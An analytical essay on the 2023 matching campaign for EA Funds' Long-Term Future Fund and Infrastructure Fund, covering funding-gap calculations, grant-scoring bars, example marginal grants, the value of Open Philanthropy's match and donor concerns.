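A fund's gap is the money it wants to spend minus the money it expects to receive. EA Funds published two calculations of the gap for the six months of the match, both in August 2023. The amount needed from the public was about $0.8M higher in the second calculation, mostly because the first contained a mistake.

### The calculation of 2 August

EA Funds wanted the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) to spend $1M a month. Based on the previous few months, Parikh expected the public to give about $120,000 a month. Open Philanthropy would add $240,000, bringing the total to $360,000 and leaving the fund $640,000 short each month, or $3.84M over six months. Since each public dollar brought in $3 including the match, EA Funds divided the shortfall by three and concluded that another $213,000 a month from the public, or $1.27M in total, would cover it.

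The announcement was easy to misread. According to its summary, EA Funds was looking to raise an additional $3.84M for the LTFF, which would otherwise have about $720,000. These add up to $4.56M instead of $6M because the $3.84M included Open Philanthropy's money, but the $720,000 excluded the $1.44M match on it. EA Funds also used "funding gap" to mean the whole amount it could confidently give to projects above its funding bar, which was $1M a month.

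Dividing by three was a mistake because Open Philanthropy had capped its match at $3.5M per fund. The expected donations and the extra $1.27M total about $2.0M, which would have required $4.0M to match in full. If the public had given exactly what EA Funds calculated, the LTFF would have had $5.5M, half a month's grants short of its target.

With *D* again standing for public donations over the six months, the fund's total new money is

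total = *D* + the smaller of 2*D* and $3.5M.

The public must give a third of any target up to $5.25M, and all but $3.5M of a higher target. The LTFF's $6M target therefore required $2.5M from the public. That is $1.78M more than Parikh expected, a gap about 40% larger than the announcement stated.

| Public donations | Match | Total | Share of a $6M budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.72M (expected) | $1.44M | $2.16M | 36% |
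| $1.00M | $2.00M | $3.00M | 50% |
| $1.75M | $3.50M | $5.25M | 88% |
| $2.00M | $3.50M | $5.50M | 92% |
| $2.50M | $3.50M | $6.00M | 100% |

### The calculation of 29 August

In the main appeal, Linch added $200,000 for operations, which raised the LTFF's target to $6.2M. Expected donations, now rounded to $0.7M, would become $2.1M with the match, leaving a gap of $4.1M. This time the calculation included the cap on matching funds. The next $1.05M from the public would bring in $2.1M from Open Philanthropy and exhaust the match, so the last $0.95M would have to come from the public alone. In total, the LTFF needed $2.7M from the public and $3.5M from Open Philanthropy.

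The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) wanted to spend $800,000 a month. Over six months, this came to $5M after Linch added the same $200,000 for operations. EAIF needed about $1.7M from the public, just under the $1.75M at which its match would run out, so the cap did not affect either of its calculations.

| Over six months | LTFF, 2 August | LTFF, 29 August | EAIF, 2 August | EAIF, 29 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
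| Target | $6.0M | $6.2M | $4.8M | $5.0M |
| Expected public donations | $0.72M | $0.7M | $0.4M | $0.4M |
| Expected donations with the match | $2.16M | $2.1M | $1.2M | $1.2M |
| Shortfall | $3.84M | $4.1M | $3.6M | $3.8M |
| Extra public donations needed | $1.27M | $2.0M | $1.2M | $1.3M |
| All public donations needed | $2.0M | $2.7M | $1.6M | $1.7M |
| Match needed | $4.0M (cap: $3.5M) | $3.5M | $3.2M | $3.3M |

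The appeal asked the public for $4.4M for the two funds together. This included about $1.1M that EA Funds expected to receive anyway. If donors gave the full amount, Open Philanthropy would pay about $6.8M of its $7M maximum.

Correcting for the cap accounts for $0.5M of the increase since 2 August, and adding money for operations accounts for nearly all the rest. The $200,000 for operations added $200,000 to what the LTFF needed from the public, because Open Philanthropy's match for the LTFF would already have run out. It added only about $67,000 to what the EAIF needed from the public, because Open Philanthropy would match that money.

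EA Funds had not yet decided to charge donors for operations. Linch and calebp said they would like to, subject to internal discussion and community feedback. Linch guessed that operations for all four EA Funds would cost about $800,000 a year and suggested that LTFF and EAIF donors each pay half. Those donors would then also cover operations for the animal welfare and global health funds, though these were much cheaper to run. Without the charge, the LTFF would have needed $2.5M from the public, but someone else would have had to pay for operations.

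### Why $1M a month?

The target depended on the LTFF's funding bar, the average score an application needed to get a grant. With a lower bar, more applications pass and the fund can spend more. Linch's figure of $1M a month assumed the bar the fund had adopted after November 2022. Bergal had estimated a suitable bar from the funding gaps and available money across longtermist work.

By August the bar was higher than that. In a comment on *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now*, Zhang explained that the fund had raised the bar a second time because it was worried about running out of cash. The gap would have been much smaller at this higher bar, but donors would not have learned much from it, because any fund can close its gap by raising its bar until it can afford every grant that passes. Bergal's bar was a better basis for the calculation because it did not depend on how much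 cash the LTFF had.

In the September question session, Linch expected the LTFF's bar to return to roughly Open Philanthropy's level by October if fundraising went well, and was not trying hard to exceed it. So the $6M target was roughly what the LTFF needed to fund everything it thought Open Philanthropy would consider good enough. Beyond that point, a donor who trusted both funders equally would have had less reason to prefer the LTFF.

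Open Philanthropy had set its own bar by working back from how much it could afford to spend each year. Karnofsky thought it would be better in theory to estimate each grant's value per dollar and compare it with that of the weakest grant Open Philanthropy would ever make. But the attempts he had seen did not produce results reliable enough to override more informal judgement. The LTFF had no large endowment from which to work out a budget, so its managers had to judge where to set the bar.

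The fund published two different figures for the cost of its post-November 2022 bar. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, which came out between the two calculations, gives the cost as roughly $5M over six months and calls this the fund's current target. On 29 August, the target for the same bar was $6M before operations. The $5M may just be a round number, since the post sorts grants into broad budget tiers. The difference matters to donors because a $5M target needs only $1.67M from the public, all of it matched, while a $6M target needs $2.5M.

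The fund's past grants don't show which figure is better. Its published totals work out to between about $760,000 a month, based on the figure in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, and $1M, based on the 2022 payouts in the August appeal. The target was at the top of that range but still plausible, since applications had risen in both number and quality during 2023.

In the appeal, two of the fund's managers gave figures lower than the official shortfall of $4.1M. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager who had just assessed a batch of AI safety applications, thought the LTFF could use an extra $2M to $3M. Habryka was enthusiastic about the next $1.3M, including the match, but unsure about the value of more than about $2M. These were quick impressions of the applications in front of them, not six-month budgets, but they suggest that the case for the first $2M was stronger than for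 the rest.

The EAIF's target had a weaker basis, since Linch had only brief input from Open Philanthropy on what met its bar. The target implies that about 74% of the EAIF's 2022 spending met that bar. Karnofsky's estimate for Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grants was 55%, and at that rate the EAIF's target would have been about $600,000 a month. That estimate covered AI and biosecurity as well as community building, so the right share for the EAIF could have been higher or lower.

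### What if the targets were 25% lower?

A 25% cut would give the LTFF $750,000 a month, close to the value of the grants it made in the year to March 2023. The EAIF would have $600,000 a month, the amount implied by Karnofsky's 55%. The table leaves out operations and uses the expected donations from 2 August.

| Over six months | LTFF, full target | LTFF, 25% lower | EAIF, full target | EAIF, 25% lower |
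|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | $6.0M | $4.5M | $4.8M | $3.6M |
| Public donations needed | $2.5M | $1.5M | $1.6M | $1.2M |
| Beyond what EA Funds expected | $1.78M | $0.78M | $1.2M | $0.8M |
| Open Philanthropy's match | $3.5M | $3.0M | $3.2M | $2.4M |

Lowering the LTFF's target by 25% cuts the extra donations needed by 56%, because the top $0.75M of its $6M budget was unmatched and would have had to come entirely from the public. The next $0.75M was matched, so it would have required only $0.25M from the public. The EAIF's whole budget was matched, so the same 25% reduction cuts the extra donations it needed by a third.

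A higher target would have widened the gap. Funding everything above the LTFF's bar from before November 2022 would have cost about $7.5M, including $4.0M from the public. The public's share would have been $1.5M more than under the $6M target, because Open Philanthropy would have matched none of the increase.

The managers thought the funds could operate on less than their targets. On 13 September, Linch wrote that the funds were no longer "very funding constrained" for the next six months, though both could use more money well. The money raised so far would let the LTFF spend about $550,000 a month and the EAIF about $250,000, far below their targets. Linch expected more donations, which partly explains the optimism. But the EAIF had less than a third of what it had said it wanted, so its $800,000 target is better understood as an estimate of how much it could spend well than of how much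 it needed to keep going.

The EAIF's later plans were much smaller. EA Infrastructure Fund's *What do Marginal Grants at EAIF Look Like?* (October 2023) still gave a target of roughly $5M for six months. In November 2024, the fund's *EAIF isn't currently funding constrained* forecast only $2.5M of grants for all of 2025, less than the fund already held. The fund was quite uncertain where to set its bar for grants and thought it might lower the bar, which would have raised its spending again.

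### Reserves and year-end donations

Neither August calculation counted the money the funds already had. The LTFF had roughly $1M in reserves and donor pledges. If it had spent all of that, it would have needed only $5.2M of new money to reach its $6.2M target. The public's share would then have fallen from $2.7M to about $1.73M, just within the match's limit. In practice the reduction would have been smaller, because the LTFF had already promised some of its bank balance to grantees and needed some cash to operate. Some of the pledges may also have been included in the donations it already expected.

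The forecast of public donations probably mattered more. Parikh extrapolated only from past trends, and the 2 August announcement based its monthly figure on the months just before the match, when donations were low. But the match would also cover the year-end giving season.

Linch guessed that the fund would receive $100,000 a month plus $1M to $2M from an ordinary November appeal, or $1.6M to $2.6M in public donations over the six months. With the match, the LTFF would have had $4.8M to $6.1M, at most $1.4M short of its $6.2M target. The official shortfall of $4.1M is therefore best seen as the gap if the fund made no appeal at all, not even its usual one. A large part of the problem was that the money would come in December, while good applications were waiting in September.

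Linch did not put much weight on the year-end guess. Linch said that if the August posts raised neither money nor promises, there would be strong reason to expect less in December too. If about $100,000 a month looked likely to become normal, Linch thought the fund should seriously consider scaling down or closing.

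## Which grants would the missing money have paid for?

Most of the missing money would have gone to individuals who wanted a few months' pay to do AI safety research or train for it. The main source is *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, in which Zhang and Parikh described what the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) would pay for at five budgets. Their examples only make sense to readers who know how the fund's scoring system works.

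### How the fund scored an application

One fund manager, the principal investigator, looked into an application's likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, then scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average was above its threshold. In the September question session hosted by Linch, the managers said that two or three people usually scored an application. More people took part when a grant was large, risky or close to the threshold.

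A score of zero meant the grant was worth no more than burning the money, and a negative score meant it would probably do harm even if it cost nothing. Managers differed in how they used the lower half of the scale. One gave mildly worrying grants a low positive score, so that more confident colleagues could outvote it. Another gave a negative score but offered to change or delete it if others felt strongly.

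This could decide whether a grant passes. Suppose two managers score a grant at +4 and a third thinks it slightly harmful. If the third enters +1, the average is 3.0, which passes even the highest bar the fund is known to have used. If the third enters −1, the average is 2.3, which fails the bar of early 2023.

The scores did not measure good done per dollar. In comments on its August 2023 payout report, the Long-Term Future Fund guessed that managers made explicit calculations for 5% to 20% of grants. One manager more often compared an application with a grant that was barely worth making. For example, if the application cost three times as much, the manager asked whether it would do more good than three such grants.

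Managers could disagree sharply about the same project. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that ran about 15 websites and other projects for people entering AI safety. The principal investigator strongly supported the grant, but two managers who examined it closely doubted that it met the fund's bar. Some worried that the group was spreading itself too thin, or that poor work would put newcomers off the field. The managers voted, and the grant passed. The fund generally leaned towards funding a project when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, because it thought such grants were more likely to be big successes than ones everyone mildly liked.

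### How far the bar rose

| Period | Average score needed | Why the fund raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | 2.0 | |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | Less money for longtermist work as a whole |
| August 2023 | 2.9 | The fund's own shortage of cash |

According to the Long-Term Future Fund, a bar of 2.5 would have ruled out 28% of the grants it made earlier in 2022, if managers had scored consistently. Similarly, in Parikh's ranking of later applications, funding everything above 2.5 would have cost about a third less than funding everything above 2.0.

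Raising the bar to 2.9 excluded more grants. These were presumably mostly the same grants as the 40% of passing grants that the fund had put on hold. If both percentages applied to the same pool of applications, fewer than half of the grants that would have passed in mid-2022 would have passed a year later.

The fund's bar for grants peaked around September 2023. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that new donations had let the fund lower it to roughly its early 2023 level, so it was still well above where it had been before FTX collapsed.

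### What each budget would buy

To show donors what their money would add, Parikh grouped the six months of ranked applications by how much money the fund would need to reach them. Parikh and Zhang then picked applications at random from each group, and Zhang altered and blended them into fictional ones. Each row below lists projects that the fund would probably not have paid for with the budget in the row above.

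| Budget for six months | Bar | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | Four months' pay for a senior contractor at a leading AI safety institution ($40,000); travel and lodging for an expert to spend three weeks with a biosecurity organisation ($4,000) |
| $1M | Above 2.9 | A year's pay for a researcher with a machine learning doctorate to try a new way of interpreting AI models ($120,000); four months for a physics doctoral student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
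| $5M | 2.5 | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000); a Spanish translation of a blog series on why this century may be the most important ever ($15,000) |
| $7.5M | 2.0 | A project management workshop for staff of longtermist organisations ($10,000); a year of theoretical AI research by someone whose earlier grant had produced no substantial results ($85,000) |
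| $10M | Below 2.0 | A trip to present a paper at a prestigious conference, although the managers doubted that the research mattered much ($2,000); a master's degree in conflict and security with a focus on AI ($75,000) |

The $100,000 budget was hypothetical. Zhang and Parikh expected many managers to quit if the fund had so little money, and expected those who stayed to mostly refer applicants to other funders. The $10M budget was nearly as unlikely, and with that much money the fund might have looked for better projects or saved some of it. The fund would have refused grants it expected to do harm, whatever its budget.

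The fund already had about $1M in reserves and promises, so the shortage mostly threatened projects in the $5M group. Linch (2023) also told donors to look at this group to see what their money would fund. The $2.16M that EA Funds expected over six months, including the match, would have paid for everything in the first two groups and a little under 30% of the $5M group. By 13 September, donors had given enough to cover about half of the $5M group, according to Linch and calebp.

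Zhang also described a typical applicant close to the bar as a final-year student or recent graduate of a top university who wanted to do independent research, take a course or read enough to choose a career. The applicant had been to effective altruism events and showed above-average but not exceptional ability. The managers did not find the proposal particularly compelling, even if the applicant's mentor did. Zhang thought the median application like this would have just passed the old bar of 2.0 but fallen slightly short of 2.5, and it had little chance at 2.9.

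### How far to trust the examples

Zhang and Parikh's main caveat was that managers mostly tried to judge whether a grant would pass, so scores far from the bar were rough. The order of projects within the $100,000 and $10M groups is therefore not very informative. Scores in the $5M group are more reliable because managers had decided real cases with a bar of 2.5 and then 2.9, both of which fall within or at the edge of that group.

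The descriptions also leave out much of what managers cared about. A $40,000 stipend for a junior engineer to continue alignment research at a well-known institution is in the $10M group, though its description looks as good as those of some projects in the $5M group. The difference was presumably the applicant's ability and suitability for the work, about which Zhang and Parikh gave only limited information. They also warned that the combined ranking probably did not closely match any one manager's opinion.

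A reader of the post criticized the sampling because Zhang and Parikh had given every application in a group the same chance of selection, whatever it cost. Donors care about where their dollars go, and the fund's grants ranged from about $2,000 at the 5th percentile to $169,000 at the 95th, so a handful of examples could easily make the typical dollar look as if it went to smaller projects than it did. The reader suggested weighting the draw by grant size and was told this was a good point.

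In practice the fund departed from the ranking. According to a comment in the September session, it had recently decided, with no manager objecting, to put nearly all of its limited money into AI alignment. Projects in other areas were therefore probably less likely to be funded than the table implies. One such project, in the $5M group, would have used $15,000 to send 10 to 20 materials engineers to a conference on reducing biological risks. Even the $4,000 biosecurity trip in the top group would have been controversial, because some managers and advisers thought a fund with only $100,000 should spend none of it on biosecurity.

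### Where the boundary lay later

In November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published ten more fictional grants, this time based only on applications it had narrowly rejected in the previous three months. Each combined details from one to three real cases. They would have cost $467,000 in total, and nine of the ten concerned AI. They included:

- $130,000 for a year of independent alignment research by someone with several well-received posts on the subject
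- $50,000 for an engineer with seven years at prominent technology companies to spend six months moving into AI safety, at half the engineer's previous salary
- $25,000 for a former academic to study how Australia would cope with a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere
- $10,000 for a British AI policy specialist to hire an immigration lawyer, since most national security jobs in the US government require a green card

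These applicants look stronger than the typical borderline applicant Zhang had described in August, which suggests that the bar was still above 2.5. The comparison is loose, because Parikh chose some of the most promising rejections. But when a reader suggested listing grants just above the bar instead, the reply was that those grants looked much the same, with no sharp drop in quality at the bar. A few months later, the bar had fallen so far that Zhang and colleagues told donors to read the list as grants the fund would "narrowly accept".

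A year after that list, in late November 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund described nine grants that it had narrowly accepted or rejected over six months. The average cost had risen from about $47,000 to $63,000, partly because of a $175,000 request for three years of doctoral research on predicting the behaviour of AI systems. Two of the nine concerned biosecurity, including $105,000 for work on security standards for DNA synthesis, and another was a $25,000 request to finish a book on international law and AI. The fund did not say which of the nine it had accepted, and a reader complained that this made the list harder to use. Neither list gives scores, so they cannot be used to compare the funding bar in late 2024 with earlier ones.

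### What the higher bar did to applicants

In August 2023, the fund held applications scoring between 2.5 and 2.9 while it waited for more donations, or tried to find another funder for them, instead of accepting or rejecting them at once. Both took time and added to delays that applicants already complained about. The higher bar also slowed decisions because managers had to choose between better projects and thought longer about each one.

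Some applicants did not know their applications were still pending. One commented on the payout report that they had applied at the end of April, emailed twice in four months and heard nothing. The fund apologised and sent an explanation. A quick rejection might have been more useful than a long wait to someone deciding whether to accept another job or renew a lease.

Referrals do not seem to have saved many projects. The Long-Term Future Fund referred two grants to other funders between January 2022 and April 2023, and Zhang and colleagues count "at least 2" in the following eleven months. These numbers may omit informal introductions. In the September session, a reader asked the fund to publish its waiting list with scores so that donors could support projects directly. The fund replied with a fictional example of an entry it could publish, but the reader wanted real projects because the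 fund's endorsement would have been a strong signal to other donors.

The fund could also have supported more projects by giving each one less than it requested. In a comment on the EA Funds announcement, a volunteer organiser wrote that getting 30% of the requested budget would be much better than a rejection. Parikh replied that managers did adjust budgets, but were wary of underfunding projects or pushing people into deals they would rather refuse. By November the fund was making reduced offers fairly regularly, but a 20% cut often made a grant unattractive to people with other options, and many applicants were asking for little more than living costs.

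### If these grants were so good, why didn't Open Philanthropy fund them?

Habryka had called the next $1.3M of grants "among the best historical grant opportunities" Habryka had seen as a grantmaker. In the question session on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked why Open Philanthropy had not paid for them. The reader pointed out that the LTFF's chair worked at Open Philanthropy, so Open Philanthropy almost certainly knew about these projects.

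Habryka argued that Open Philanthropy lacked the staff to take over the LTFF's work. He guessed that its longtermist community-building team, which seemed best placed to take on the LTFF's applicants, made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight people. That is a little over 50 grants each, so the LTFF's 250 a year would have required about five more people. Zhang suspected that Habryka's original, much lower figures were wrong, and estimated that all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist teams together made about as many grants as the LTFF, each 10 to 20 times larger. If so, taking over the LTFF's work would have roughly doubled the number of grants those teams had to process. Small grants need less checking than large ones, so both comparisons probably exaggerate the extra work. Still, Habryka expected most of the LTFF's grantees would have waited many months for an answer from Open Philanthropy,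 or received a quick suggestion to try the LTFF.

Bergal's more direct reason was that Open Philanthropy had no open call for technical AI safety, where most of the grants Habryka had in mind probably belonged. If Bergal's estimate of a 10% overlap among higher-rated applicants is roughly right, most of the people seeking these grants had never applied to Open Philanthropy, so it had not rejected them. Open Philanthropy did find some individuals and research groups by other means, and Bergal thought it might fund some participants in SERI MATS. Bergal advised against concluding that a project was poor value just because Open Philanthropy had not paid for it, but did not endorse Habryka's high opinion of the grants.

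The Long-Term Future Fund's *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* (2024) made a similar argument about funders in general. Some accepted applications only at certain times or wanted a long track record, and many were too worried about their reputations to support controversial work. A recent graduate asking for four months' pay in August could easily fall outside all their programmes.

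These answers explain why Open Philanthropy did not assess the projects itself, but not why it did not give the LTFF enough money to fund them, since the LTFF's managers had already done much of the assessing. Habryka said a large grant to the LTFF was the only practical way for Open Philanthropy to pay for such projects, but favoured a fairly modest sum because the LTFF was also short of staff. Under the match, Open Philanthropy was willing to pay two thirds of the cost of these grants, up to the cap, but only if someone else judged them worth the other third.

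## How good a deal was the match for a donor?

While the match lasted, Open Philanthropy added $200 to every $100 a donor gave to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), so the fund received $300. This did not necessarily make the gift three times as good, because Open Philanthropy might have given the LTFF the $200 anyway or put it to another good use.

### Was the match real?

A match is illusory if the large donor would give the same amount to the same charity whatever anyone else did. In *FarmKind's Illusory Offer* (2024), Jeff Kaufman, a critic of donation matching, recalls telling donors to one campaign that its match was illusory in this sense and inviting them to join in anyway.

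The LTFF's match was probably real. Zhang was reasonably confident that Open Philanthropy would not have given the LTFF this money without the public donations. Zhang also ran the appeal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund. When a donor there called the match "too good of a deal", Zhang replied that its altruistic value could be much less than threefold, because the money came from Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget rather than from Moskovitz's personal spending or a charity like Make-A-Wish. Zabel had said much the same in EA Funds' announcement. Other longtermist projects probably lost two dollars for every dollar the public gave.

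Parikh's first comments on the subject did not address what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with its matching money. When St. Jules asked whether the value of a gift depended on this, Parikh explained that the estimates under discussion measured how useful money was to the two funds. Parikh did not have a good sense of Open Philanthropy's alternatives. Kaufman, also commenting on the appeal by Linch and calebp, pointed out that donors in effective altruism generally care about what is useful to the world.

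### What was a matched dollar worth?

Count a dollar spent by the LTFF as worth 1, and let *v* be the value of a dollar in Open Philanthropy's other use for it. The donor's own dollar adds 1. The match moves two more dollars to the LTFF, and each of them gains 1 but loses *v*. So

value of $1 given = 1 + 2(1 − *v*) = 3 − 2*v*.

| Value of an Open Philanthropy dollar elsewhere (*v*) | Added by the match | Value of $1 given |
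|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | −1 | 0 |

Zhang gave the figures of 1.2 and 2.8 in the comments on the appeal. A donor would get the full threefold effect only if Open Philanthropy's other longtermist grants were worthless. If those grants were better than the LTFF's, the match would do harm, and at *v* = 1.5 the harm would cancel out the good done by the donor's own dollar.

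The table leaves out what the donor would otherwise have done with the money. Suppose the alternative was a project about as good as Open Philanthropy's other grants, and so also worth *v*. Choosing the LTFF instead would gain 1 − *v* without the match and (3 − 2*v*) − *v*, or 3(1 − *v*), with it. For this donor, the match tripled the gain or loss from choosing the LTFF but could not change which choice was better. Someone who thought the LTFF 10% better than the alternative would gain 30 cents per dollar instead of 10, and someone who thought it 10% worse would lose 30 cents instead of 10.

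In the appeal, Linch and calebp guessed that the funds' past grants were similar in quality to Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety and community building, judged by what was known when the grants were made. They called this a loose claim. If it also held for new grants, *v* would be close to 1 and the match would have added almost nothing.

But new grants in August 2023 were probably better than past ones, because the LTFF had raised its bar so much. In a September question session, Zhang thought the LTFF's marginal grants were noticeably better than Open Philanthropy's, which would put *v* below 1. Zhang gave no ratio, and expected the gap to close by around October if fundraising went well. If Zhang was right, the match was worth most to the earliest donors, even though the advertised rate never changed.

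The value of *v* also depends on when Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent the money, which Zabel did not say. If it would have made a few more grants that year, *v* is the value of those grants. But it had very large reserves and few grantmakers, so it might have kept the money for years, in which case *v* is the value of the last dollar it will ever spend. Zhang was "very confused" about how much that dollar was worth.

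Zhang also warned against treating Open Philanthropy only as a source of money to redirect. If Alice thinks her dollars do ten times as much good as Bob's, and Bob thinks the reverse, the formula implies that each gains by capturing the other's money. But if they know each other well and cooperate elsewhere, they can probably find a better arrangement. This objection is weaker here because Open Philanthropy itself offered the money.

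### When the match added nothing

The formula applies only if a donation caused Open Philanthropy to give more. Once a fund reached the match cap, another dollar to that fund was worth only a dollar. The same was true before the cap if other donors would have reached it by the deadline anyway, because an early gift then only used matching money that would otherwise have matched a later gift.

If others would fill the match with probability *p*, the expected value of giving $1 is 1 + 2(1 − *p*)(1 − *v*). At *p* = 0.5, this is 1.5 for *v* = 0.5 and 1.1 for *v* = 0.9, compared with 2 and 1.2 if others would certainly not fill the match.

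For the LTFF, *p* was probably high by mid-September. Linch (2023) reported on 13 September that the fund needed about $650,000 more to fill its match and ideally wanted another $1M in unmatched donations after that. Recurring donations alone might have brought in $450,000 by the end of January, and Zhang had earlier guessed that an ordinary year-end appeal would raise $1M to $2M. The match filled in December, well before the deadline. Most individual donors could therefore have stayed away without reducing the total the LTFF received from Open Philanthropy, though their gifts may have brought some of that money forward. This reasoning applies only to donors individually, because the match would not have filled if they had all stayed away.

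The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) was still $1.25M short of its cap in September and seemed unlikely to reach it. In December, Zhang suggested that donors who were roughly indifferent between the two funds might prefer the EAIF, if they thought either fund used money better than Open Philanthropy did. The formula supports this suggestion. If an EAIF dollar was worth 0.9 and an Open Philanthropy dollar 0.8, $1 to the EAIF was worth 3 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.8 = 1.1, more than an unmatched dollar to the LTFF.

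At least some donors seem to have understood this. In August 2024, when Kaufman criticised another match, run by the animal charity fundraiser FarmKind, a commenter asked why nobody had objected to Open Philanthropy's. One of the LTFF's managers replied that it would be sad if people had given because they saw the match as a large multiplier. The manager thought donors should have taken the ratio as Open Philanthropy's view of its fair share of the LTFF's costs, and then asked whether the split was reasonable. Kaufman would have preferred a final grant of fixed size, so that donors didn't have to do the calculation, but was less worried about this match than about those aimed at the general public. A donor who had given a fairly large sum wrote that the matching money had felt like "just a small bonus". That is one person's recollection, but several donors who replied to the 2023 appeal also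 asked the right questions.

### Now or later?

The appeal said it was an unusually good time to give. Aaron Bergman, a reader, asked how soon "right now" meant, and whether $100 that day was worth $105 in a week or in a month. Parikh guessed that $100 now was worth as much to the funds as $140 in three months, or about $350 in six months, after the match had ended. Parikh called the numbers mostly a gut impression.

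An increase of 40% in three months is 160% a year, or 284% if it compounds. The six-month figure looks even more extreme, but most of it is only the loss of the match:

| When the donor gives | Donor's gift | Match | Fund receives | Increase over $300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $100 | $200 | $300 | |
| In three months | $140 | $280 | $420 | 40% |
| In six months | $350 | none | $350 | 17% |

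Of the $350, the first $300 replaces the original gift and its match, so only $50 compensates for waiting, which is about 36% a year with compounding. The two guesses are hard to reconcile because they imply that money would be less scarce in November than in February. That could happen if large gifts arrived in the autumn and income then fell when the match ended, but the numbers are rough and may simply be inconsistent.

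For a donor who cared about the world as a whole, the six-month figure should have been much lower. If Open Philanthropy's other grants were 90% as good as the LTFF's, $100 given now was worth $120 of LTFF spending instead of $300. Under Parikh's other assumptions, a donor could do as much good by giving $140 six months later.

Habryka also thought that giving now was substantially better than giving in December, because larger funders would probably have stepped in by then and many of the waiting applications were urgent. If the fund had made no appeal until November, Zhang would probably have preferred an extra $10,000 immediately to an extra $20,000 in December. But the appeal had already brought in other donors, which left Zhang "pretty confused" about the right number.

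Tyler Maule, another reader, found 160% a year implausible. If money was worth that much more now, Maule argued, someone should already have acted on it, for instance regular donors by giving early or taking out loans. Maule also doubted that a grantee would turn down $14,000 in three months for $10,000 today. Daniel Eth replied that the appeal was taking the first step towards getting someone to act by telling donors about the shortage. More money now would also let the fund support more people, rather than give the same person a smaller grant sooner. Parikh guessed that those extra grants were about 40% more valuable per dollar than the extra grants the fund could make in a few months.

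Maule then asked why the LTFF could not pay in instalments. Many of the marginal grants were salaries for 6 to 12 months, so the fund could pay half up front and the rest when larger donors arrived. The fund answered that living on a 12-month grant was already precarious. With only three months guaranteed, many grantees would spend much of their time looking for other work, and some would leave for universities or companies. Project leaders would struggle to hire anyone, and the fund might not be able to support a graduate student for part of a semester.

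These drawbacks are real, but Maule's answer was good. As a donor, Maule would rather support 14 researchers imperfectly, in instalments, than 10 of similar quality with all the money up front. If the 40% figure was right, instalments would have had to be very damaging to be worse than rejecting good applicants. The fund partly conceded the point by saying it was not sure it agreed with Parikh's numbers. It was comparing $100,000 in hand with $140,000 that someone might be thinking of giving but had not mentioned, so it could not plan around the larger sum.

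The remaining option was to borrow. On 1 September, Maule suggested that a fund expecting $3M to $6M by the end of the year could reasonably borrow $300,000, and offered to lend some money personally. Maule would give to the LTFF immediately if EA Funds passed 120% of the amount to its Animal Welfare Fund in December. The 20% premium was half what Parikh had guessed. Maule acknowledged that claiming the match on such a gift would seem an abuse. Zhang welcomed the offer and said the fund might accept it if, on 20 September, it was still very short of money, had firmer promises for the end of the year and could not find a cheaper lender. Zhang also invited anyone with a large, definite gift to get in touch. If tax law let a donor give either $20,000 now or $28,000 in January, a written promise of the larger sum might be better, because EA Funds could possibly borrow against it.

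By 13 September Zhang no longer considered the LTFF very short of money. Parikh's premium may have been about right for the first few hundred thousand dollars, which paid for urgent grants that the fund had already assessed. The premium is much harder to defend for later gifts.

### Why some donors held back

#### Slow decisions

The median wait for an answer was about four weeks, and Linch said the average was about two months. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* puts the average at 54 days but describes it as unstable. A few very long waits probably account for much of the gap between the median and the average. The fund still promised on its website to answer within eight weeks, and typically within four.

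One commenter, Ryan, called this severe malfunctioning. The average included many easy decisions, so hard cases presumably took much longer, and applicants sometimes had to send several emails after a deadline passed. Ryan agreed that the field needed an alternative to Open Philanthropy but thought donors should perhaps look for one elsewhere. Zhang called the criticism "very fair" and pointed donors to Manifund, which was faster. Parikh disagreed, having heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy and other funders in the field. An experienced charity fundraiser guessed that a one-month reply was faster than at least 95% of institutional funders, and a two-month reply faster than 80%.

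The fund was not slow by the standards of other charitable funders, but it broke promises that people relied on when planning their lives. Zhang and Parikh agreed that the fund should give applicants more accurate expectations, but neither thought that doing so would have increased its impact by more than 10%.

JJ Hepburn, a former applicant to the Long-Term Future Fund, gave reasons to think the damage was greater. Hepburn had run AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, and said in August 2023 that dealing with EA Funds was a significant part of the decision to close it. In later posts, Hepburn argued that certainty matters more than speed, so that someone promised an answer in 30 days who gets it in 35 is worse off than someone promised one in 90 who gets it in 85. Several people told Hepburn that they had received grants but never reapplied because of how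 the fund had treated them, and some potential donors knew more unhappy applicants than happy ones. People who never reapply do not appear in a fund's statistics, so its managers could easily have underestimated this damage.

Hepburn wanted fixed rounds, with applications and donations closing on the same day, so that managers would know their budget and could rank all applications together. The reply was that some of the fund's best grants needed a very quick decision, and others took far longer to assess than a fixed round would allow. Hepburn thought separate funds should serve these needs.

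#### Grants to friends

Some donors suspected that the funds favored people their managers knew. The appeal presented the open application form as a safeguard, since it let the funds rely on formal channels instead of informal networks. But in Kagan's experience as a fund manager, busy managers relied on personal contacts and other people's impressions, which made known applicants much more likely to get money. They found it easy to fund effective altruists and rationalists, but were much more likely to miss promising people outside those communities. Kagan blamed the lack of time and structure, and thought full-time managers could help.

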